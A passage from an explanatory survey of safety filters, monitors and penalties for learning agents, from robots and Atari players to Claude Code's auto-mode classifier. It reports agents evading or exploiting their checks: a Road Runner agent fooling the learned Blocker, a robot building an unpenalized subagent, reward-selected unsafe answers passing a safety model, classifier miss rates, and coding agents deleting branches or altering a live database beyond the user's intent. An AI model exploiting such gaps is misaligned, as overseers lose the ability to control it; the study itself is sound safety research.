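An estimate can also fail by labeling too many states unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai tested an earlier method that learns only from safe runs and labels the results of unusual actions as unsafe. In a simple navigation task, it gave that label to some states that other recorded runs had passed through safely. Agents using the resulting filter reached their goal in only 6% of episodes on average, and with one controller they collided every time.

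*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests unforeseen hazards more directly. They use a world model, as AnySafe does, and point out that such models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar situations. In one example, a car drives into a forbidden area that was missing from the model's training data. The model predicted that the car would jump out of the area to a safe place, so a filter based on this prediction would allow the drive.

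Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions differ. The predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of training data. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the state as a failure, and it also steers the robot away from states that would inevitably lead to one. In a simulation, the training data were 1,000 drives that never entered the dangerous region, so they included no failures. The filter still correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. But when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states.

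This test suits the method, because the recorded drives had avoided exactly the region that was dangerous. A harder task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starts:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
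| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Conservative training (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |

Adding disagreement to a filter for known failures cut failures by a third but made the filter replace five times as many actions. A version using total uncertainty, meant to show what happens when a filter does not separate ignorance from ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Conservative training alone did worse than a filter for known failures, which is hard to reconcile with the good results of Tabbara and Sibai. The tasks and methods differ too much to say why.

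### Predicting failure without examples of it

Filters that treat unfamiliar states as dangerous raise false alarms when the agent could have coped. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to reduce these false alarms by requiring a second sign of trouble. Their monitor, built for robots that learn by imitating people, raises an alarm but does not choose a safer action. It learns from 10 to 50 successful runs and needs no failed ones.

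The first sign is an unfamiliar camera image. The researchers train a network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, using only images from successful runs. The copy is accurate on similar images and usually poor on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures unfamiliarity. The second sign is that the policy has no clear next movement. The monitor samples many possible movements from the policy and measures how scattered they are. Two tight groups are normal when the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, but a wide spread suggests that the policy has not settled on a movement.

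They tested the monitor on five tasks, three simulated and two real, and induced failures by changing things such as the size of the blocks. The results depend on whether an alarm requires both signs or just one, and on how the thresholds are set:

| Signs required | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both | Band around the average | 72% | 16% |
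| Both | Time-varying | 91% | 35% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either | Time-varying | 100% | 95% |

With both signs and a time-varying threshold, the alarm came on average at 30% of the maximum run length, early enough to be useful. But at these rates, if only one run in a hundred fails, about 38 of every 39 alarms are false. The monitor that caught every failure also raised an alarm in nearly every successful run.

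Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions for the constant and band thresholds, but not for the time-varying threshold. None of these thresholds has a corresponding limit on missed failures, because proving one would require examples of failures.

Estimates based on unfamiliarity also miss dangerous situations that look normal. A full opaque bottle looks exactly like an empty one, so a monitor trained on camera images of safely handled empty bottles would have no basis for flagging a full one. Avoiding the unfamiliar is especially a problem for an agent that is still learning, because it can't find a better way to do its task without trying something new.

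### The Bayesian oracle

A filter could estimate what might plausibly happen in a situation instead of checking whether the situation is familiar. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose keeping a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. Each theory's own probability starts at a prior and rises or falls with how well the theory predicts the observations. The filter then uses the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible.

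Here is how this would work for the robot on the ledge, with three theories about how often it slips on a fast step. The second is true, but the robot has taken 20 fast steps without slipping:

| Theory: slip rate per fast step | Prior probability | Probability after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.776 |
| 0.05 (true) | 0.4 | 0.222 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of about 0.01 for the next fast step, which is much too low. The cautious estimate uses only the theories that pass a filter, which depends on a number α chosen by the designer. The filter ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α = 0.01 it keeps the first two, and the estimate is 0.05, which is correct. With α = 0.001 it keeps all three, and the estimate is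 0.2, four times the correct value. With α = 0.5 it keeps only the first, and the estimate is zero.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(harm | true theory) ≤ highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

for every action at every step. In the example, α = 0.01 and the true theory has a prior of 0.4, so the bound holds with a probability of about 97%. The reason is that the true theory produces the data, so the evidence is unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The true theory therefore probably stays on the list, and the highest estimate on the list can't be lower than the true risk. Unlike many guarantees for learned estimates, this one still holds when the agent's behavior changes during training.

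Requiring high confidence makes the filter more cautious. If there are 1,000 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of 0.001, and 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00005. The filter then has to consider very improbable theories, some of which may predict that harmless actions are dangerous.

An experiment with an "exploding bandit" shows the tradeoff. The agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action has ten features that are present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. The agent has to learn the list by trying actions, but if any single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The filter covers all 1,024 possible lists.

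Over 10,000 episodes, a filter with a small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. A large α usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 0.5. Values in between left the agent able to work, but the filter then performed only about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

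Even knowing each action's exact risk did not prevent explosions when the threshold was loose, because a risk of 0.1 per action compounds to 0.93 over 25 steps.

The experiment was also a favorable case, since the true list was always among the 1,024 that the filter considered. If the true theory is not among those considered, its prior is zero, no α satisfies the condition, and the guarantee no longer holds. More data may not help. Bengio and colleagues note that when the truth is missing and the observations are independent, the probabilities converge on the theories that come closest to predicting the data. These theories can still badly underestimate the harm from a particular action. Suppose the robot slips on half of its icy steps and never on dry ones, one step in ten is icy, and every theory considered assumes a single slip rate for all steps. As the robot gathers data, the theories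 that remain plausible will all have a slip rate close to the average of 0.05, so the highest estimate will also be about 0.05, although the risk on an icy step is 0.5.

Nobody can write down every theory about a complex environment, so a practical version needs a broader way to represent them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a neural network to estimate the probability that statements in ordinary language are true, given a large body of evidence. A guardrail would use the network to predict the harm from each output and withhold those that are too risky. Such a network could account for many hazards that no engineer has put into a formula. But the paper's safety argument measures harm by the probabilities that the evidence supports, which may differ from the true ones if the data are thin or the prior is bad.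 The argument explicitly excludes harm from such errors.

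## How can the agent exploit the estimate that constrains it?

An agent may by chance run into a hazard that its filter misses. Training makes this more likely because it changes the policy to increase reward, and some of the filter's errors allow the agent to get more reward.

Suppose the robot's filter allows 1,000 ways to cross the ledge. In 990 of them the robot walks, which is safe and takes 100 seconds. In the other ten, which the filter allows by mistake, it runs, which takes 20 seconds but has a 40% chance of ending in a fall. A robot that chose among the allowed crossings at random would run 1% of the time, but one trained on a reward for speed will learn to run every time if running earns more reward on average, even counting the falls. If the ten unsafe crossings were slower than walking, the robot would avoid them and the filter's mistakes would do no harm.

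A filter's miss rate on typical actions is a poor guide to how often a trained agent will fail, because failures also depend on whether the unsafe actions it misses earn more reward than the safe alternatives. They often do, since speed and closeness to obstacles tend to raise both risk and reward. An algorithm that repeats whatever earned reward can learn to choose these actions without any intention to cheat.

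### Safety hacking

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyzes this effect for a common way of using language models. The model generates N answers to a prompt. A safety model rejects those it rates as unsafe, a reward model scores the rest, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Safety hacking occurs when that answer is unsafe despite having passed the safety model.

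They split the problem into contamination, the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and amplification, the extra chance of selection that the ranking gives to unsafe answers. To see how the two interact, pick any reward score t. Let a be the probability that a single answer is safe, passes and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The user certainly gets an unsafe answer if at least one unsafe answer that passes scores above t and no safe one does. Therefore

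P(unsafe result) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

If 1% of answers pass wrongly and outscore every safe answer, then a is 0, b is 0.01 and the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N. The best of 100 answers is then unsafe with probability at least 0.63, and the best of 500 with probability at least 0.99. Even if 0.1% of answers are safe and score above t, the bound for the best of 100 is 0.57.

A better safety model may only delay the problem. Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe answers dominate at the highest scores, the probability of an unsafe result approaches 1 as the number of sampled answers, N, grows, however few unsafe answers pass the safety model. If one answer in a million wrongly passes and outscores all the others, about three million samples make an unsafe result 95% likely, even though the safety model and the scoring model could both look almost perfect on average.

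In a simulation, 39% of answers were safe and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the safety model correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe answers that passed as on the safe ones. With one sample, 2.3% of the answers that passed were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, the selected answer was unsafe 99.96% of the time, and its average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the answers that passed did not have this effect.

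The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues gave 714 harmful prompts to the language model Qwen2.5-7B and collected 256 answers to each. They used Llama Guard 3 as the safety model, compared two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, and had a separate classifier judge which answers were unsafe. These are the results when at least one answer passed:

| | One answer | Best of 256, Beaver | Best of 256, Skywork |
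|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe result | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Because only unsafe answers passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Because an unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.) With 256 answers, a safe one was nearly always available, but Beaver ranked an unsafe one first often enough to make the result worse than with a single answer. Skywork ranked the same answers, after the same safety decisions, and made the result better than with a single answer. A good reward model can therefore compensate for some of a filter's misses, but it may not keep doing so with more samples. The classifier that judged the answers can be wrong, so the comparison between reward models is more informative than the exact percentages.

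One way to limit amplification is to stay close to the original distribution, the mix of answers that would pass if nobody ranked them. Wachi and colleagues measure the departure from it by a number C, which is 1 for a random choice among those answers and grows as the choice concentrates on a few of them. If κ is the contamination, then

P(unsafe result) ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ = 0.01 and C = 2, the probability is at most 0.11, however many answers the model writes. Picking the best of 100 answers that all pass raises C to about 50 and the bound to about 0.71.

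The limit doesn't remove the contamination, because it can't identify which answers passed wrongly. It also reduces the influence of a reward model that happens to favor safe answers. With Skywork, a selection method that stays near the original distribution gave unsafe results 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the best of 256. Conservative safety critics use a related limit that keeps each new policy close to the last one, but many small updates can still move a policy far from the behavior the critic learned from.

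The theory assumes that the model writes its answers independently and that the reward model ranks them once, but an agent in training uses each result to decide what to try next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such feedback amplifies a filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test this.

### A filter that imitates a human

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents to play Atari games without causing a single catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each action the person blocked, so it could learn from each attempt.

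The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. They set its threshold aiming for no misses and accepted some false alarms. Like a safety critic, the Blocker is a learned filter, but it learns from human judgements made before any harm occurs, so it doesn't need recorded failures.

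The researchers chose an event in each Atari game to stand in for a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. The agent can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the human overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

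In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues also tried the Pong Blocker on other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every attempt, and the agents still mastered the game. Pong was an easy case, though, because the Blocker only had to recognize when the paddle was about to go too low.

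Road Runner was harder. The player earns points while running from a coyote, and dying at a precise moment makes the player repeat part of the first level. Points are easier to earn there than on the second level, so an agent can increase its reward by dying. The Blocker detected the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first.

After 16 million frames, the agent found another way past the Blocker. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The Blocker probably failed because a player at the top of the screen looked different from the examples the Blocker was trained on. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for images that fool the Blocker. There was little warning during the first 16 million frames apart from a few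 spikes in the death rate.

The researchers then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. At the new rate, another 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths.

More labeled examples might have helped, but they take human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it with the formula

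human time = time per label × (all observations / catastrophic observations) × catastrophic observations needed

In Pong, the Blocker learned how low the paddle may go from 120 catastrophic examples. The person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Catastrophes were this frequent because an untrained agent often tries to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

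They estimated that in the game Montezuma's Revenge, a person would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had reached all the ledges it could fall from. They suggested using agents that deliberately seek out catastrophes early in training, while a person is there to block them. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation. But the component that decides when to call must not miss any new danger, so it faces the same problem as the Blocker.

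### Satisfying a formula without serving its purpose

Hand-designed functions don't depend on training images, but an agent can still satisfy the formula in ways its designers did not want. For example, a filter that requires a time-to-collision of at least 2 seconds allows both the slow and the fast car from the earlier table, so an agent rewarded for speed will learn to drive like the fast one.

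Penalties for lost options have the same weakness. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The remedy is a stepwise baseline, which compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at just the last step.

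Amodei and colleagues noticed a similar gap in 2016 when they considered penalizing an agent's empowerment, which measures how precisely the agent can control its surroundings. An agent that can choose whether to press a button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is very high, although the notes may affect nobody.

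Attainable utility preservation tries to stop an agent from becoming very powerful by penalizing changes in its ability to collect auxiliary rewards. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact penalties himself, raised an objection to this method based on subagents, which are other agents that the first one builds.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns its reward by standing on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Suppose this reward is worth 100 points and loses 10% of its value with each step of delay. Two moves from a teleporter, the robot could collect about 73 points. It could collect 81 if it were one move closer and about 66 if it were one move further away, and it is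 penalized for either change. If the penalty is heavy enough, it works as intended at this stage, and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and reaches the blue button without becoming powerful.

Suppose the robot can build a second robot from materials within reach. While building, it stays two moves from a teleporter, so its own ability to collect the auxiliary reward doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. The second robot has the same goal, but its actions aren't penalized. It enters a teleporter, becomes powerful and goes straight to the blue button. Meanwhile, the first robot stands still, which never carries a penalty. The formula measures only what the first robot can do, although the designers wanted to prevent any robot from becoming that powerful.

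Alex Turner, who had introduced attainable utility preservation with two colleagues, replied in 2020 with a new version that drops the auxiliary rewards and instead measures the agent's ability to achieve its actual goal. A subagent that kept this measure low would also get in the way of the goal, so the agent would have less reason to build one.

Armstrong answered that the robot could program its subagent to act differently depending on when it was finished. A subagent finished on time would first hold the robot back for one turn, while one finished a turn late would start on the goal immediately. The expected reward from continuing to build would then be no higher than from pausing for a turn, so there would be no difference to penalize. Turner largely accepted this and saw the underlying problem as the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, but expected that a better design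 could solve it. Others objected that the new version can no longer prevent ordinary side effects, such as a broken vase.

Whether building a subagent avoids the penalty also depends on the baseline. Relative reachability with the original baseline compares states of the world, whoever brought them about, so building a subagent doesn't avoid the penalty. With the stepwise baseline it does, because the robot that built the subagent can stand still while the subagent acts. Switching to the stepwise baseline to protect the vase therefore creates the subagent loophole. Armstrong's objection is a thought experiment and only concerns agents that can build and program others, but it shows that a penalty can fail even when the agent's score is measured correctly.

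### Hazards that the shield's model leaves out

A shield that calculates correctly on a correct model doesn't have this kind of error. If it allows some risk, the agent may use all of it, but the total stays within the limit. A perfect filter keeps the agent inside the largest safe set and changes only actions that could take the agent out of that set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter also doesn't reduce the agent's reward in the long run.

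The filter never changes the actions of a policy that is already safe, so the best safe policy earns as much with the filter as without it. Every other policy becomes safe when the filter corrects it, so none can earn more than the best safe one. Therefore, a learning algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered environment has also found the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards. The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the environment doesn't change, and that a perfect filter exists. It also requires a failure probability of exactly zero, so it doesn't apply to the ledge, where the robot can slip at any speed.

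If a shield's model is wrong, the agent can exploit the error. Suppose the model has the correct slip rates for most of the ledge, but not for a polished strip where the robot can move faster and is more likely to slip. Training will draw the robot to the strip, where the shield underestimates the risk.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes a filter that uses a model to predict the flight of a small drone and allows for prediction errors up to a set limit. In simulation, the researchers set the limit to the largest error they had measured. On the real drone, the largest error was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so they set the limit to the average error plus three standard deviations, or 0.052. The filter's guarantee therefore did not cover some errors they had already measured. The agents trained in simulation, so they could not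 learn where the real errors were. An agent that trained on the real drone might learn to fly where the model is most wrong, if flying there earned more reward.

### Relying on correction

Even when a filter works perfectly, the agent may learn to rely on it. In the braking car example from the section on barrier functions, the filter brakes at 3.9 m/s² whether the agent proposes to coast or to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car ends up in the same place and the agent earns the same reward either way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* uses the term "action aliasing" for this replacement of many unsafe actions with the same safe one.

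Under action aliasing, an accurate critic of future reward gives the same estimate to all these unsafe proposals. The slope between them is zero, so an agent that learns by following the slope gets no signal that it should brake. (Kushwaha and Biron's stalled training runs had a similar cause.)

The usual remedy is to penalize the squared size of each correction. With a weight of 0.1, the car's agent loses about 1.5 points for proposing to coast and about 3.5 for proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s², so it now has a reason to propose braking.

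*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tests this on four simulated tasks. With the learning algorithm A2C, the penalty clearly improved performance in balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor, where the safest state is also the most rewarding. It helped slightly in managing a building's energy use, but made performance slightly worse in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles. The penalty's weight is hard to choose, since large values sometimes made performance considerably worse in the pendulum task.

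Engineers can also build the filter into the policy and calculate how each correction changes the executed action. The slope the policy learns from then disappears however inaccurate the critic is, whereas small errors in the critic can leave a useful slope when the filter is part of the environment. In tests with TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, several runs with a built-in filter failed to learn. Adding training terms that discourage corrections largely solved the problem and made the built-in version at least as good as the penalized alternative, but the built-in version took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

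Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far agents come to depend on a filter. They trained agents to fly a simulated drone along a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it exactly meant breaking the limits. The table gives the average return, out of a possible 250, when they tested the finished agents with and without the filter:

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
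|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the agents flew well as long as the filter corrected them and failed almost completely without it. With a penalty of 10 or more, the average return was the same with or without the filter. But without it, all the agents broke the limits, including those with the largest penalty. An agent that earns the same return without its filter may therefore still need it for safety.

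### Learning to cooperate with a filter

Relying on a filter can be acceptable if the filter stays in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety critic and a fallback policy against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the robot to play with this filter in place, without penalizing it for the filter's corrections.

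They compared it with robots that had trained by four other methods without a filter, and then added the same filter to those robots after training. These are the results in simulation:

| Training method | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added later | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 56% | 51% | 84% | 88% |
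| Penalty for violations | 53% | 54% | 76% | 89% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 38% | 41% | 65% | 84% |
| Penalty with adjustable weight | 37% | 45% | 69% | 92% |

The robots trained with the filter won 77% of their games and were safe in 90%. Adding the filter later made the other robots about as safe, but hardly better at the game. They kept proposing unsafe actions, and the corrections interrupted their play. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter to the robots in the first row reduced their wins from 68% to 46%. The robots trained with the filter had learned tactics that rarely triggered unnecessary corrections.

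These results also provide some evidence that the robots did not exploit the filter's misses much. A robot has many chances to discover those misses if it trains with the filter, but none if the filter is added after training. Yet the two groups were about equally safe. One reason may be that a violation lost the game immediately, whereas in Road Runner the catastrophe led to more points.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, with perfect filters, two players who always act safely can learn strategies that neither can exploit. Their learned filter was not perfect, and one game in ten still included a violation. In a test against a human, a real robot was safe in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender.

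### Blocking compared with penalizing

Saunders and colleagues also compared blocking catastrophic actions with penalizing them. After the period of human oversight, some agents could take catastrophic actions but received a large penalty for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

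In Pong, the reason was forgetting, the same problem that intrinsic fear was meant to solve. The researchers measured how often an agent with a Blocker still tried to enter the zone after mastering the game. The table gives the attempts per episode:

| Choice of action | Training continues | Training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

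During training, the policy's probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker stopped every catastrophic action the agent attempted. With a penalty instead, the agent would have relearned to avoid the zone only after causing a catastrophe.

Blocking also worked better than penalties in the drone experiments. Agents trained without a filter or a penalty broke a limit on 83% of training steps. The most effective penalty reduced this to 67%, and agents did not learn the task when penalties were larger than those in the study. The filter reduced it to 0.2%, and the remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits. The task was a hard test for penalties because the agent received more reward for following the path outside the permitted area.

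Neither a block nor a penalty based on the same estimate protects against the filter's misses. A penalty that grows with the estimated risk may be easier to exploit, because the agent can learn which small changes lower the estimate without lowering the real risk, whereas a block reveals only whether an action passes. Similarly, a language model trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behavior. Results from the Road Runner agent don't show which method is easier to exploit, because it faced both a block and a penalty.

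The two methods can work together if the block stays in place and a modest penalty on corrections gives the agent a reason to propose safe actions itself. Stopping training once the agent is good enough would also help, because a fixed policy can't forget what it has learned about danger and no longer searches for actions that the filter wrongly allows.

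## How do these estimates perform on language-model agents that use computers?

The agents in most of the experiments so far were robots, vehicles or game players. Language-model agents instead receive a task in ordinary language and carry it out on a computer by running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages. Some of their actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup, can't be undone. Engineers can't describe the state with a few numbers such as speed and distance, because it includes every file, account and server the agent can reach.

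All three kinds of estimate have counterparts for agents that use computers. The simplest is a written rule that always allows or always forbids certain actions. Like a barrier function, it needs no recorded failures and gives no probability. The counterpart of a shield is a probability calculated from a model of the agent's behavior, built from records of earlier runs. The counterpart of a safety critic is a language model that takes a proposed action and either judges whether it is safe or predicts its consequences. The language model usually relies on general knowledge and written instructions rather than the agent's past failures, so the kinds of estimate overlap more than they do for robots.

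Nearly all the evidence comes from finished agents, not agents in training. Miss and false-alarm rates measured on a finished agent should be fairly accurate for the start of a training run on similar tasks. They are probably too optimistic for later stages, because training can reinforce actions that the filter misses (safety hacking). Even at a low miss rate, misses accumulate over the many thousands of tasks in a training run.

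### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, often without paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that decides on these requests in the user's place. In one incident the company logged, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter a live database. Both agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended.

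Auto mode combines fixed rules with a learned judge:

- Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. Users can add rules of their own.
- Another fixed rule allows the agent to edit files inside the project it is working on, because developers can review such edits through version control.
- A classifier, which is itself a language model, checks everything else, including shell commands and web access.

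The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, or command output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data irreversibly or switching off logging. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

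Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the number of dangerous actions let through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for safety, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The set is small because it includes only actions from real sessions that someone refused or flagged afterwards, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same things as people, its real miss rate is higher.

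In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Estimating the probability of an outcome more accurately would not correct these errors, because the same outcome can be acceptable or a failure depending on what the user wanted. Deleting a branch, for example, is a failure only if its owner wanted to keep it.

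### Comparison with human approvers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

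The experiment shows how poorly people check a long series of routine requests. It is weaker evidence of how a careful owner would check them, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had none of their own data at risk. Auto mode still missed 11% of commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

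Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto-mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The comparison was not randomized, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

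Two outside firms tested auto mode with attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without the filter, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

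### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. The benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 simulated server administration tasks that involve canceling jobs, restarting services, or deleting stored files or code branches. In one task, the user wants some old jobs canceled, but other people have similar jobs running on the same system. An answer key lists what the agent may change. A language model compared each action with the key, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

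The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Actions | Out of scope | Missed | Within scope | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits exempt from checking | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Auto mode exempts edits to files inside the project folder from its check, and this fixed rule, not the classifier, caused 51 of the 115 misses. The simulated systems kept their records in that folder, so editing a file could have the same effect as running a command. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tools at hand, not trying to avoid the check. The rule is reasonable for source code, which developers review before using it, but less so for files that control a running system. The exemption still applied in the version that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested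 six months later.

More worryingly, the classifier itself blocked 30% of the out-of-scope actions that it checked and 32% of the permitted ones, so blocking three actions in ten at random would have worked about as well. When the stakes were higher because a task involved live systems, auto mode blocked more actions of both kinds but was no better at telling them apart. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no filter.

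### What the two miss rates measure

Anthropic's 17% miss rate and AmPermBench's 81% can both be right. The 17% is for the classifier alone, so the closest AmPermBench figure is 70%. The remaining difference comes largely from the choice of actions. Anthropic collected actions that had seemed wrong to someone, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions. The mix in practice is unknown, but if nine in ten dangerous actions resembled Anthropic's and one in ten resembled the benchmark's, the classifier would miss about 22%.

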